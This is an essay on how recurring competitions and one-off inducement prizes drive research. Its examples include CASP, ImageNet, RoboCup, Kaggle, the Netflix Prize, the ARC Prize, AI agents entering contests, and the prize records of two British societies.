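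After the conference, assessors and leading teams describe their findings and methods in a special issue of the journal *Proteins*, so the next contestants can build on them. In 2022 the Wallner group did best on complexes of antibodies and their targets, a particularly hard category, by running the program AlphaFold many times with varied settings. For 2024 a group called MassiveFold expanded this procedure and produced about 8,040 models for each of many targets, and the organisers gave these models to every contestant. The extra models did little for accuracy overall, but they helped some of the weaker groups.

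The CASP organisers also revise the test. In 2022 they added RNA, a molecule related to DNA, and the small molecules that bind to proteins, which matter for drug design. In 2024 they initially withheld the number of copies of each chain in a complex, because researchers outside the contest often would not know it. Many groups worked it out for about 70% of the targets. For 2026 they dropped single proteins from one test of accuracy estimates and asked teams to estimate the accuracy of their own RNA and DNA predictions. That cycle began about 16 months after the previous conference, with targets scheduled for release from May to July and results for a December conference.

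Holding a competition regularly also has practical benefits. *Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024), a guide for organisers, explains that contestants expect a recurring challenge and reserve time for it, and advises organisers to release earlier winning solutions as open-source code. The guide also reports that a 2020 contest on running electricity grids, with 300 participants, cost about €390,000. Prizes, travel and the conference took roughly €30,000, and the rest paid for data, engineering and scientific design, much of which a series can reuse.

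### ImageNet, 2010 to 2017

ImageNet was a large collection of labelled photographs, and the yearly challenge used more than a million of them for training. A program had to sort new images into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. It could make five guesses per image, and the top-5 error counted only the images for which none of the five matched the correct label.

| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Fall from previous year | Winning entry |
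|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | NEC and University of Illinois |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | Xerox Research Centre Europe |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | AlexNet, University of Toronto |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | Clarifai |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 43% | GoogLeNet, Google |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 46% | ResNet, Microsoft |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 16% | Trimps-Soushen |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% | SENet, Momenta and University of Oxford |

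The error fell about twelvefold in seven years, or by 30% a year on average. This only loosely matches the steady decline Liberman describes. The first two editions brought little progress, and then AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers, cut the error by more than a third in one year. Neural networks won every later edition, and each winner could build on published predecessors. ResNet was far deeper than AlexNet, and connections that let information skip over layers made it trainable. By 2015 the winning program had a lower error rate than the roughly 5% that a trained person had reached on a sample of the test.

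This is the strongest of the three records on speed, but it covers one narrow task. The organisers used the same test images for the main task from 2012 onwards, so the later scores are easy to compare, but teams had several years to adapt to those images.

### CASP, 1994 to 2024

Kryshtafovych and colleagues recall that the early editions mostly tested whether prediction methods were useful. Progress on proteins with no known relative was slow, and in 2016 the best teams still scored about 40 out of 100 on the hardest targets. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, first entered in 2018.

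| Edition | Best results for single proteins (score out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | About 40 on the hardest targets |
| 2018 | AlphaFold: median 58.9 on the hardest targets, against 52.5 for the runner-up |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2: median 87.0 on the hardest targets and 92.4 on all targets |
| 2022 | Median of the best predictions slightly above 2020 |
| 2024 | Almost no change from 2022 |

According to CASP, contestants first got the overall fold of most proteins right in 2018. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 matched the accuracy of experiments on 70 of nearly 100 targets, The Decoder reports. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that contestants did not miss any target's fold in 2024.

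Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the flat scores since 2022 to errors in the measured structures, which prevent any prediction from matching them perfectly. The remaining weak results are mostly for large proteins. Of the 54 units that the assessors scored in 2024, 21 had a best score below 90, and only three of these came from proteins of fewer than 500 amino acids.

Continuing the contest after its success in 2020 produced useful results, because the organisers had widened it. Scores for predicting the contacts between proteins in a complex rose sharply between 2020 and 2022 and by less in 2024, when the average was about 0.8 out of 1. Easier targets may explain some of the 2024 gain. More than 30% of the complexes that year were very difficult, and each group predicted only about a quarter of these correctly, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. For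 RNA, the new deep-learning methods were no better than older ones.

### RoboCup, 1997 to 2026

The first RoboCup, in Nagoya, Japan, in 1997, drew more than 5,000 spectators (Noda, Suzuki and colleagues, 1998, *RoboCup-97*). Manuela Veloso, one of the founders, remembers about five teams of small wheeled robots and eight to ten teams of larger ones (AIhub, 2026, *A history of RoboCup with Manuela Veloso*). By 2013 the event had 2,500 participants from 40 countries. *Simulation leagues* (2014) also reports that a search for "RoboCup" in one literature database returned over 23,000 results, although that counts mentions, not advances. The 2026 event had 364 teams from 45 countries and regions (陈, 2026, *2026机器人世界杯收官*).

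RoboCup's first humanoid contest, in 2002, consisted of a few limited exercises, according to the RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026). *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics* (2023) describes how organisers then made the tasks harder each year, following a plan that leads to a match against the human world champions in 2050. For 2026 they merged two leagues into one Humanoid Soccer League.

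On 5 July 2026, in Incheon, South Korea, B-Human from Bremen beat HTWK Robots from Leipzig 4–0 in the first match between teams of 11 humanoid robots. The match took place after the official competition and lasted one half, according to DFKI, the German research centre that co-runs B-Human. B-Human played a second demonstration match of this kind later in the year.

These matches were a step forward, but the 2050 goal is still far off. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) gives the league's largest field as 308 square metres, and a full-size football pitch is more than 20 times larger. Official matches in the team's division had three or five players a side. The team's first priority for future work is to track and play a ball in the air.

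RoboCup also lacks the kind of rating scale its founders admired in chess. A 4–0 score shows which team was better that day, but no rating compares the 2026 robots with those of 2002. RoboCup's record therefore relies more on milestones and less on measurement than the other two.

### Who made the advances?

Critics of the series can accept all three records and still argue that the contests displayed progress other people had paid for, rather than producing it. AlexNet's designers trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. CASP had run for 24 years before a wealthy company entered and sharply raised the scores within two editions. Both teams in the 11-a-side match used humanoids from Booster Robotics, a Chinese manufacturer, and 38 teams at the event used its machines, according to Xinhua's *'2026 세계로보컵' 인천서 폐막...中 칭화대 훠선팀, 대회 2연패 달성* (2026). Even the president of the RoboCup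 Federation attributed the large improvement in play to new hardware and new AI.

Supporters reply that a new method changes a field only when other researchers believe in it, and a trusted common test can convince them quickly. In 2012 AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, and the next-best team's was 26.2%. The organisers calculated both figures on images whose labels the teams had not seen, so sceptics could not attribute the gap to a favourable choice of data. The next year, most leading entries used the same kind of network. Escalante and Kruchinina write that the challenge did not cause these inventions but served as a catalyst and test bed for them.

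Corke, Dayoub and colleagues (2020) argue in *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* that standard data, competition and fast online publication together explain why computer vision advanced faster than robotics, and that datasets without a competition have minimal impact. They complain that robotics papers often show a machine working once without reporting how often it fails. But their comparison cannot isolate the effect of contests, because the two fields differ in many other ways. For example, an image program can run millions of tests in a day, while robot tests are slower because the machine has to move. Several speech-recognition groups had also adopted deep neural networks by 2012, so computer vision would probably have done the same within a few years without the ImageNet contest, whose clearest contribution was to shorten that delay.

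The case for CASP is stronger, since its results spread before anyone could download the winning program. DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2 at the 2020 conference. David Baker's group at the University of Washington used related ideas to build RoseTTAFold, which it published in July 2021, the same month DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code. By 2024 most groups working on complexes relied on some version of AlphaFold, and many adopted AlphaFold 3 even though it appeared during that year's contest. CASP did not fund any of DeepMind's research, but without its blind test DeepMind would have found it harder to prove that its predictions rivalled experiments.

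RoboCup offers a different kind of evidence, because the series itself supplied part of the technology. One RoboCup league had used commercial Sony robot dogs since 1999, and the team B-Human had used a commercial humanoid called NAO for years. Booster Robotics therefore exaggerates when it says, in *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title* (Jiang, 2026), that teams used to build their robots from scratch and can now concentrate on perception and teamwork. B-Human had less than six months to prepare its new Booster robots, which are twice as tall as the NAO and more than three times as heavy. It wrote new software for walking, kicking and detecting the ball, but kept most of the code that a robot uses to estimate its own position and those of its teammates.

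The larger teams caused a problem that RoboCup researchers had already solved. B-Human's robots assign players to positions by comparing the distances each would have to travel. A program can check all 720 possible assignments for six outfield players, but ten players have about 3.6 million. Checking those took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the robots need an answer every 17 milliseconds. Hasselbring and colleagues cut the time to well under a millisecond with a faster method that researchers from the simulation league had published in 2015.

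B-Human won all eight of its official matches at RoboCup 2026, scoring 73 goals and conceding three. It beat HTWK Robots, which also used robots made by Booster, 8–1 and 6–0. If the purchased robots alone had decided these matches, HTWK Robots should have come closer. B-Human credits both its older passing software and its new walking and kicking skills, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

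A recurring series can also lose momentum. Veloso says that before the switch to humanoids, things had "stalled a bit", with the same teams, rules and kinds of achievement. She also thinks that leagues for rescue, factory and household robots had diluted the original goal. Letting contestants shape a competition keeps them involved, but they may protect the events they already do well in. The international event will now concentrate on humanoid football, and the other leagues, including one in which Veloso spent 20 years, will continue at regional level.

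A series also needs money in years when it has little to show. Public grants have supported CASP, but in 2025 it needed a one-time gift from Google DeepMind, enough for about 12 months, according to a forum post by boboviz (2025) that relays a report by the news site STAT. DeepMind is also the most successful contestant in CASP's history.

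## The case for combining the two

A recurring series can run short of money, and a one-off challenge may go for years without a result. Some organisers think a single design can avoid both problems. They set one hard goal, keep a large prize open until a team reaches it, and meanwhile hold a yearly contest with smaller prizes for the best work so far. DARPA did something close to this when it reran its desert race with the same goal.

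The smaller prizes matter because a distant goal is worth little to a team that expects to miss it. Suppose a team thinks it has a 1% chance of winning $1 million this year. Entering is worth $10,000 to it, which would not pay for many weeks of work. Adding a yearly prize of $50,000 that the team has a 20% chance of winning doubles the value of entering. Research on contests also supports smaller prizes. Stolovitzky and colleagues list low entry barriers and small intermediate rewards among the factors that make a contest succeed. Lemus and Marshall (2025), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, tested prizes that depend on what happens during a contest as well as on the final ranking, and both their model and a randomised trial showed significantly better results.

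### Kaggle as a permanent platform

Kaggle, which Google bought in 2017, combines the two forms in another way. Each contest is a single event with its own sponsor and deadline, but accounts, rankings, shared code and discussion forums carry over from one contest to the next.

In a typical Kaggle contest, teams download training cases with the answers and test cases without them, then submit predictions for the test cases. Kaggle divides the test cases into two parts and does not reveal which cases are in which part. It scores one part immediately and posts the result on a public leaderboard. The score on the other part decides who wins, and Kaggle keeps it secret until the contest closes. In the $500,000 Heritage Health Prize, which ran from 2011 to 2013, 30% of the test cases counted towards the public score and 70% towards the hidden one.

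The split between public and hidden cases makes it harder to win by tuning an entry to the public ones. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) examined 57 large Kaggle contests and found that public and hidden scores were almost perfectly correlated. In 79% of the contests, the winner was among the top three on the final public leaderboard.

Kaggle also awards medals, which count towards permanent titles such as Master and Grandmaster. In a contest with 1,000 or more teams, only the top 10% receive one. A separate ranking uses points. Under the formula that Kaggle adopted in 2015, each member of a team earned

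100,000/√m × r^(−0.75) × log₁₀(1 + log₁₀ N) × e^(−t/500)

where m is the number of people in the team, r its final rank, N the number of teams and t the days since the contest ended. Someone who won alone against 999 rivals started with about 60,000 points, and someone who came tenth with about 10,700. The last factor halved every score roughly once a year, so a contestant who stopped competing slid down the ranking. This gave Kaggle some of the pull of an annual series without any annual event.

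Most players in Lemus and Marshall's data entered only one contest, but 63% of the teams in the top quarter of the scores had competed in more than one. The people who keep competing are therefore a fairly small, skilled group, and they can carry methods from one subject to another. A 2014 contest on detecting the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, offered only $13,000 in prizes and drew 1,785 teams. Stolovitzky and colleagues report that none of the top ten were particle physicists, and that some of the new methods came from oceanography.

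### What the leaderboard does to effort

Showing the ranking during a contest could help or hurt. A contestant who is far behind may give up, while one who had planned to stop may see that more work is needed. Lemus and Marshall found both reactions after an entry raised the best public score by at least 0.01 on their standardised scale. Most teams submitted about 4% less often, but teams that finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more often.

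Every Kaggle contest has a leaderboard, so the data cannot show directly what would happen without one. Lemus and Marshall built a model in which each contestant weighs the expected gain from another submission against the effort it would take. They fitted it to each contest and simulated the same contest with the rankings hidden. On average, the leaderboard increased submissions by 21%, mostly from stronger contestants, and raised the best score by 1.7%, though it lowered the best score in about a fifth of the contests.

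To check the result without relying on the model, the researchers ran 44 contests for students at the University of Illinois and hid the leaderboard in half of them, chosen at random. The contests with a leaderboard again drew more submissions and produced higher top scores, though the gain in quality was small compared with the gain in effort. The data also show that a team's later submissions were only slightly better than its early ones, and that differences between teams were much larger. A platform therefore probably gains more by attracting and keeping good contestants than by pushing everyone to work harder.

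Continuous rankings may not be the best design for every task. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026), in *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, study a contest in which each player either succeeds or does not. The organiser gets the most effort by giving no feedback at first, then announcing successes as they happen, and giving players who succeeded early a better chance of the prize. This contest is more like a race to a fixed goal than like Kaggle, where scores rise gradually.

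### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental company, released about 100 million ratings that 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. It offered $1 million to the first team that could predict hidden ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Cinematch's error on the hidden ratings was 0.9525 stars, so a team needed 0.8572 or lower.

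In each year without a winner, Netflix paid a $50,000 progress prize to the leading team, provided it had improved on the previous year's best by at least 1% and published its method.

| Year | Prize | Winner | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Progress, $50,000 | Researchers at AT&T Labs | 8.43% |
| 2008 | Progress, $50,000 | The AT&T group with an Austrian team | 9.44% |
| 2009 | Grand, $1 million | Both of these with two engineers from Montreal | 10.06% |

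The first year of the Netflix Prize brought more than four fifths of the required 10% improvement, and the rest took nearly two more years. Teams joined forces because their methods made different mistakes, so averaging their predictions was more accurate than using any one method alone. When the eventual winners passed 10% in June 2009, everyone else had 30 days under the rules to beat them. A coalition of rivals called The Ensemble matched the winners' error to four decimal places but lost because it submitted 20 minutes later.

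Each progress prize was worth 5% of the grand prize. The progress prizes forced the leaders to publish while the contest was still open, so rivals could use the best methods the following year. The grand prize gave the leaders a reason to continue after the easy gains were gone.

### The International Aerial Robotics Competition

The robotics engineer Robert Michelson founded the International Aerial Robotics Competition at Georgia Tech in 1991. It gives university teams a mission that no flying robot has yet carried out, and they attempt it every year until a team succeeds. The organisers then set a harder mission.

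| Mission | Years | Task | Completed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1991–1995 | Carry a metal disc across an arena | Stanford |
| 2 | 1996–1997 | Map drums at a toxic waste site and take a sample | Carnegie Mellon |
| 3 | 1998–2000 | Find survivors in a disaster area | Technical University of Berlin |
| 4 | 2001–2008 | Fly 3 km, enter a building and send back pictures | Nobody |
| 5 | 2009 | Explore the inside of a building | MIT |
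| 6 | 2010–2013 | Enter a guarded building and swap a memory stick | Tsinghua |
| 7 | 2014–2018 | Herd moving ground robots without outside navigation aids | Zhejiang |

The purse grew by $10,000 for every year a mission stayed open, so Tsinghua received $40,000 in 2013. These sums are tiny next to the XPRIZE purses. Universities could justify entering because students did much of the work and could learn from it even when they lost.

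This design avoids a problem with RoboCup, where nobody can say exactly how much better this year's robots are than those of a decade ago. A mission is either complete or incomplete, and seven missions in 28 years give a rough record of what small autonomous aircraft could do. The record cannot show how much of the progress came from the competition, since cheaper sensors and processors were also improving all flying robots.

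After eight years of the fourth mission, Georgia Tech had demonstrated the separate skills, but no team had performed the whole sequence within the 15-minute limit. The organisers ended the mission and divided the $80,000 purse among the leading teams. The finalists in XPRIZE Wildfire also failed to combine parts that worked separately, but the fourth mission's organisers could give the next generation of students a related task the following year.

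### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize, an annual contest that began in 2024, uses puzzles devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. The original grand prize was for scoring 85% on hidden puzzles, and smaller prizes go each year to the best scores and papers. Entries run on limited hardware with no internet connection, and prize winners must publish their code.

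| Edition | Teams | Papers | Best prize-winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,430 | 47 | 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| 2025 | 1,455 | 90 | 24.0% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| 2026 | 8,466 across two contests | 708 | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2; 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 |

The organisers replaced the first set of puzzles with a harder one in 2025 but kept the threshold at 85%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people without training could solve every task in the new set. The best program solved 24% and won $25,000.

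ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* announced that 2026 would be the last year for these puzzles, so the grand prize would no longer require a fixed score and would go to the top score at the deadline, whatever it was. It guaranteed $500,000 for the five best scores, with a bonus for reaching 85%.

The guarantee turned out to be unnecessary. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the organisers announced on 4 December 2026 that four teams had passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25% and won about $450,000, including a paper award. The four teams also shared a $150,000 bonus, although the earlier terms had promised $200,000 to the first team to qualify.

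The 2026 edition added a contest, ARC-AGI-3, in which a program has to learn small video games without instructions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers a $700,000 grand prize for a score of 100% and carries the money over to the next annual contest if nobody reaches that score. It also guaranteed $75,000 for the best final scores and $75,000 for the best published entries at two dates during the contest. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, so the grand prize remains open.

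Deck and Kimbrough pointed out that a team expecting to copy its rivals has a reason to wait. These mid-contest payments address that problem by rewarding teams for publishing early. At the first date, in June, ARC Prize (2026) gave first place to Tufa Labs for The Duck, which plays each game by writing and running short programs. The organisers describe The Duck as a spiritual successor to the program that won an earlier preview contest, and the second- and third-place entries both built on a template that the organisers had published. Tufa Labs revealed its method in June and still won in December.

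Commercial models improved faster. When ARC-AGI-3 opened in March, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By mid-November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with software that carried its reasoning over from one move to the next, and 70.3% in the organisers' standard set-up. Commercial models that run on their owners' servers cannot win the contest, so the grand prize now pays for reaching this level with published code and modest hardware.

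### The AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets created in 2023, has a similar structure. It offers a $5 million grand prize for a publicly shared AI model that performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and progress prizes on Kaggle for the best results along the way.

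The first progress prize, in 2024, drew 1,161 teams. The winner, Numina, answered 29 of 50 problems correctly and received $131,072. ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* reports that 392 people were entering their first Kaggle contest and that 32 of them finished in the top 100. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes how a team from the chip company answered 34 of 50 in 2025, within five hours on four graphics processors. The third contest opened in late 2025 with larger rewards. *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a forum post from that December, reports that a team had already answered 38 problems and that about $1.59 million was available for reaching 47. The problems change with each edition, so these scores are not directly comparable.

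Companies overtook this contest too. In July 2026 the Chinese firms Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their models had earned full marks on that year's Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) had launched a narrower contest that allows only three families of fully open models and in which experts grade complete proofs for six problems. A funder who wants mathematical ability can now buy it from a company, but a strong model that anyone can inspect and modify is harder to find.

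### AI agents as contestants

AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, can now do much of a Kaggle contestant's work. In 2024 OpenAI built a test called MLE-bench from 75 finished Kaggle contests. The best agent did well enough for a bronze medal or better in 17% of them. By January 2026 a system called ML-Master 2.0 had reached 56%, and the underlying models have improved greatly since. Winning solutions to many old contests are online, so models may have seen some of them in training.

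Leading entries to live contests also use agents. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several agents write and test programs for each puzzle in separate workspaces, and another examines their answers and revises them. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests guesses about a game's rules and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed or rejected.

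The ARC Prize had almost six times as many teams in 2026 as in 2025, but they were spread over two contests, which averaged 2.9 times the 2025 field. Cheap AI help may be one reason for the growth, but larger prizes could explain most of it. Guaranteed payments for the top ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from $50,000 to $500,000, and in the simple contest model a tenfold increase in the prize attracts about 3.2 times as many teams. Teams also made only slightly more submissions each, an average of 11.6 compared with 10.4, though submission limits may have held the number down.

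If entry becomes very cheap, the model predicts that effort will spread thinly. Ten equal teams competing for $30,000 spend $2,700 each, while 1,000 teams spend about $30 each. Total spending is similar, but the sponsor gets many shallow attempts instead of a few deep ones. That is useful when the answer is a lucky combination of known methods, but much less useful when a team needs months to develop a new method.

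Cheap submissions also weaken the leaderboard. Lemus and Marshall estimated that a submission cost an average of $171 in their contests, and the ranking helped contestants decide whether another was worth the expense. Their model predicts that if submissions cost nothing, everyone will submit as often as the rules allow. In an early example described by Marot and colleagues, one contestant set a program to submit slightly altered entries five times a day, the maximum. He reached first place on the public leaderboard but came seventh on the hidden data.

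Medals will lose some of their value if they mainly reflect who ran the best agent. Much of what contestants gain is reputation, so they may then want more cash for the same effort. Beginners may also learn less, because an agent can produce a respectable entry without its user understanding the problem. A sponsor may ask why it needs a contest when it could run the same agents itself. A contest is still useful if entrants bring methods or equipment that the sponsor lacks, and the hidden test gives an impartial comparison. The ARC organisers made the 2026 first prize conditional on an interview, which can show whether a winner understands the entry.

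### Incremental work and unused winners

Critics say that yearly prizes encourage teams to polish existing methods, because a small, safe improvement is the surest way to win something within a year. There is evidence for this. The 2007 Netflix winners combined 107 algorithms, and Frieder attributes his ARC results to many complementary choices, none of them decisive. Tufa Labs said that its June entry gained more from better base models, which other organisations had trained, than from hand-built tools.

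Organisers can reward new ideas separately from scores. In 2025 the ARC Prize gave $50,000 to the best paper, twice the award for the best score. The winning paper, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, described a network with seven million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, far too low to win on score. In 2026 another small model, trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A single contest judged only on score would not have rewarded the first result, whereas a series that also judged papers gave others a reason to pursue it.

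A different criticism of the Netflix Prize is that the company never fully used the system it paid $1 million for. In 2012 the Netflix engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico explained that the final blend was more accurate, but the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. Netflix had also moved from mailing DVDs to streaming, where it could observe what people watched and relied less on their star ratings. It did put two algorithms from the 2007 progress-prize entry into service, after adapting them to handle five billion ratings instead of 100 million.

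The Netflix Prize gives some support to combining a one-off challenge with a recurring competition, because its $50,000 yearly prize produced the part that Netflix used. The AT&T researchers might not have entered for $50,000 alone, though, so the grand prize may deserve some of the credit. The rules also contributed to the rest going unused, since they rewarded accuracy and set no limit on the computing that an entry could use. The ARC and mathematics prizes do limit computing, which makes winning entries easier for others to run.

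Those limits do not prevent a goal from becoming outdated. Netflix had promised to keep its contest open until at least 2011 and could not fairly change the target once thousands of teams had worked towards it. The ARC organisers announced new terms for each edition, so they could replace the puzzles after 2024, but teams that had built their programs for the old set then had to start again on a harder one.

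## Do prizes create work that would not have been done?

Counting entrants or winners can overstate how much new work a contest creates. Teams may enter projects they would have finished anyway, drop equally useful work to take part, or hold back a finished invention until the contest opens. Williams points out that earlier writers on prizes gave little attention to how to evaluate whether a prize had succeeded.

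The most detailed evidence comes from two British societies that offered prizes every year for decades. Their records support opposite conclusions about whether prizes create new work, and this seems to be partly because their rules differed.

### Inventors who stayed away

Khan (2017) gives the most thorough version of the sceptics' case in *Prestige and Profit*, a study of the Royal Society of Arts, which was founded in London in 1754. Each year the Society published a list of inventions and improvements that it would reward with cash or medals. It refused to reward patented inventions and required winners to give up any claim to a patent, so an inventor with a promising machine had to choose between a prize and a patent.

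Most inventors who could choose between a patent and a Society of Arts prize seem to have chosen the patent. In Khan's random sample of about 2,500 of the Society's awards from 1754 to 1850, only 14.8% were for patentable inventions. Between 1754 and 1782 the Society offered about £150,000 in prizes and paid out about £28,000. More than half of the money paid went to the "polite arts", such as painting and sculpture, and only 16% to manufacturing and mechanics. Most of the prizes never attracted a claimant. In 1795 the Society was still offering premiums for spinning wheels, decades after manufacturers had mechanised spinning.

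Individual cases show how inventors chose between prizes and patents. The Society's committee voted to give John Morris, a Greenwich carpenter, 20 guineas for better window shutters, but he gave up the money and took out a patent. Samuel Clegg patented a profitable gas meter in 1815, and the Society gave its gold medal for someone else's small improvement on it. Bryan Donkin, one of the Society's vice-presidents, won two gold medals for minor machines while patenting his major inventions in printing and textiles. Adam Scott accepted 30 guineas for a plough on condition that he sold it for two and a half, then charged four times as much under a patent filed in another person's name.

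A prize of fixed size appeals most to people whose inventions would earn less than the prize on the market, a pattern economists call adverse selection. Khan tested this idea by counting the patents that inventors had filed by 1890 in the field of each award. Fields in which the Society gave gold and silver medals had fewer patents than others.

The Society itself lost faith in prizes, and by the Great Exhibition of 1851 it was lobbying for a better patent system. Henry Trueman Wood, its longtime secretary, wrote in his 1913 history that the Society's efforts had been "quite futile".

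Khan makes a strong case that a prize will miss the best inventions if winners have to give up their patents. She has less evidence on whether the prizes created work. Her negative correlation between prizes and later patents would also appear if the Society had chosen problems that the market neglected, as prize advocates recommend, because few patents would have followed there anyway. The Society did best with subjects that nobody could patent, and its successes included an 1802 award to the lifeboat builder Henry Greathead. Most modern sponsors let contestants keep their patents, so their entrants do not have to choose between a prize and a patent as Morris did.

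Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, extends the criticism to samples from Britain, France and the United States, including industrial exhibitions. She concludes that systems in which officials hand out rewards had several weaknesses, some perhaps inherent in operating outside the market. At American industrial fairs, for example, richer exhibitors were more likely to win gold and silver medals. This criticism of the judging applies less to a contest in which engineers test the machines.

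### A century of farm machinery contests

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show with prize contests in a different town almost every year from 1839 to 1939. It announced most of the prizes a year ahead and allowed inventors to hold patents as well. Its engineers tested reaping machines on working farms at harvest time and compared ploughs with a dynamometer, which measures the force needed to pull them. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards and matched them with British patents.

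Adverse selection looks much weaker in the Society's contests. Brunt and colleagues found that almost two thirds of the inventions on a standard list of important agricultural machinery had been entered. The cash cannot have been the main attraction, because the average prize was £9.70 for the 662 winning machines with a known price, and the average price of one machine was £30.25. In 1848 manufacturers complained that even a winner did not recover the expense. But a winner could advertise the Society's approval, which probably helped sell machines.

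To estimate the effect of the prizes, the researchers sorted the machines into 12 categories, such as ploughs, harvesting machinery and dairy equipment, and tested whether a category drew more entrants and more patents in years when the Society had offered more money or medals for it. Their method compares each category with itself over time. It also adjusts for each category's long-run trend and for anything that affected all categories in the same year, such as a cut in patent fees.

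One serious problem remains because the Society chose where to offer prizes. If it favoured machines that inventors were already improving, patents would rise in the prize categories even if the prizes had no effect.

The period from 1856 to 1872 avoids this problem. The shows had outgrown the Society's capacity to test everything, so in 1855 it set up a fixed three-year rotation: tillage and drainage, then the cultivation and harvesting of crops, then machines for preparing crops for market and feeding cattle. The Society could no longer move the plough prizes forward in response to a burst of activity in ploughs. If plough patents still rose in plough years and fell in between, the rotation was probably the cause.

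The table gives the main estimates. The last column repeats the estimates for the rotation years, adjusted for prize money, which the Society often offered alongside a gold medal.

| Change in what the Society offered | Outcome | Whole century | Rotation years | Rotation years, allowing for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize money doubled | Entrants | +7% | +12% | – |
| One more gold medal | Entrants | +53% | +144% | +11%, not significant |
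| One more gold medal | Patents | +2%, not significant | +16% | +12% |
| One more gold medal | Renewed patents | +9% for 1853–80, not significant | +23% | +15%, not significant |

The effect of money on entry is the most secure result, though it is far smaller than the 40% that the simple contest model predicts. The model yields the observed 7% only if cash made up about a seventh of the value of winning. Entry also depended more on the number of prizes than on their size. Doubling the number of cash awards at the same average value brought 23% more entrants, while raising the average value brought slightly fewer. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* gives the increase as 33%, which appears to be the raw regression coefficient, 0.332, that the 2011 draft converts to 23%.

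Manufacturers could enter machines they had already built, so more entries do not prove that there was more invention. Patents are better evidence, especially renewed ones, because the owner had to pay a £50 fee by the end of the third year to keep a patent in force. In the rotation years, a gold medal was associated with 12% to 16% more patents in its category and 23% more renewed patents. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%.

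One reason for caution is that the effects on patents disappear outside the rotation, both over the whole century and from 1853 to 1880. Brunt and colleagues trust the rotation years most because they expect the Society's own choices to exaggerate the effect at other times. If they are right, the estimates for the longer periods should be too high, yet they are close to zero. The Society may instead have directed its prizes to machines that were lagging behind, which would hide a real effect. Or the result for the rotation years may be partly luck, since it rests on 159 observations in ten categories. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the whole century, at least five of them after the rotation had ended.

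The rotation fixed the year for each group of machines, but the Society presumably still decided which of them deserved a gold medal. The causal argument is therefore stronger for prizes in general than for gold medals, which produced the largest estimates. Some of these estimates also shrink once the calculation includes money. The effect on renewed patents falls from 23% to 15% and is no longer statistically significant.

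### New inventions or redirected effort

Even a real rise in plough patents might come at the expense of work on threshing machines. Brunt and colleagues checked for this by tracking individuals. Of the 705 people who entered contests during the rotation, 454 entered at least twice, and 95 of these changed category. They tested whether people were more likely to change when the new category offered larger prizes or more medals. They ran the same test on 573 people who had filed more than one agricultural patent, 300 of whom had changed category.

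Neither test found a significant effect, but with so few people the estimates are imprecise. Among contest entrants, the best estimate is that a gold medal raised the odds of changing category by 50% or more, though the data are also consistent with no effect. The result for patent holders is more reassuring, since the best estimate is a slight fall in the odds. Neither test can detect engineers who gave up work outside agriculture to build reapers.

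Among people who never entered the contests, a gold medal was associated with about 20% more patents and 36% more renewed patents, both larger increases than among all inventors. Brunt and colleagues suggest that everyone learned from the prize list which problems were worth solving. If so, counting only entrants' work would understate a contest's effect. But interest in those machines may have been rising for some other reason, and the Society may have offered gold medals because of it.

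The researchers acknowledge two more ways in which the estimates could be too high. Inventors may have patented machines they would otherwise have left unpatented, because a public show exposed them to copying. Inventors could also delay a patent until the year of the relevant show because the rotation was predictable, so the fixed calendar makes this bias more likely even as it removes another. The estimates could also be too low, because the patent counts miss any unpatented inventions that the prizes prompted, as well as patents filed before or after the year of the show.

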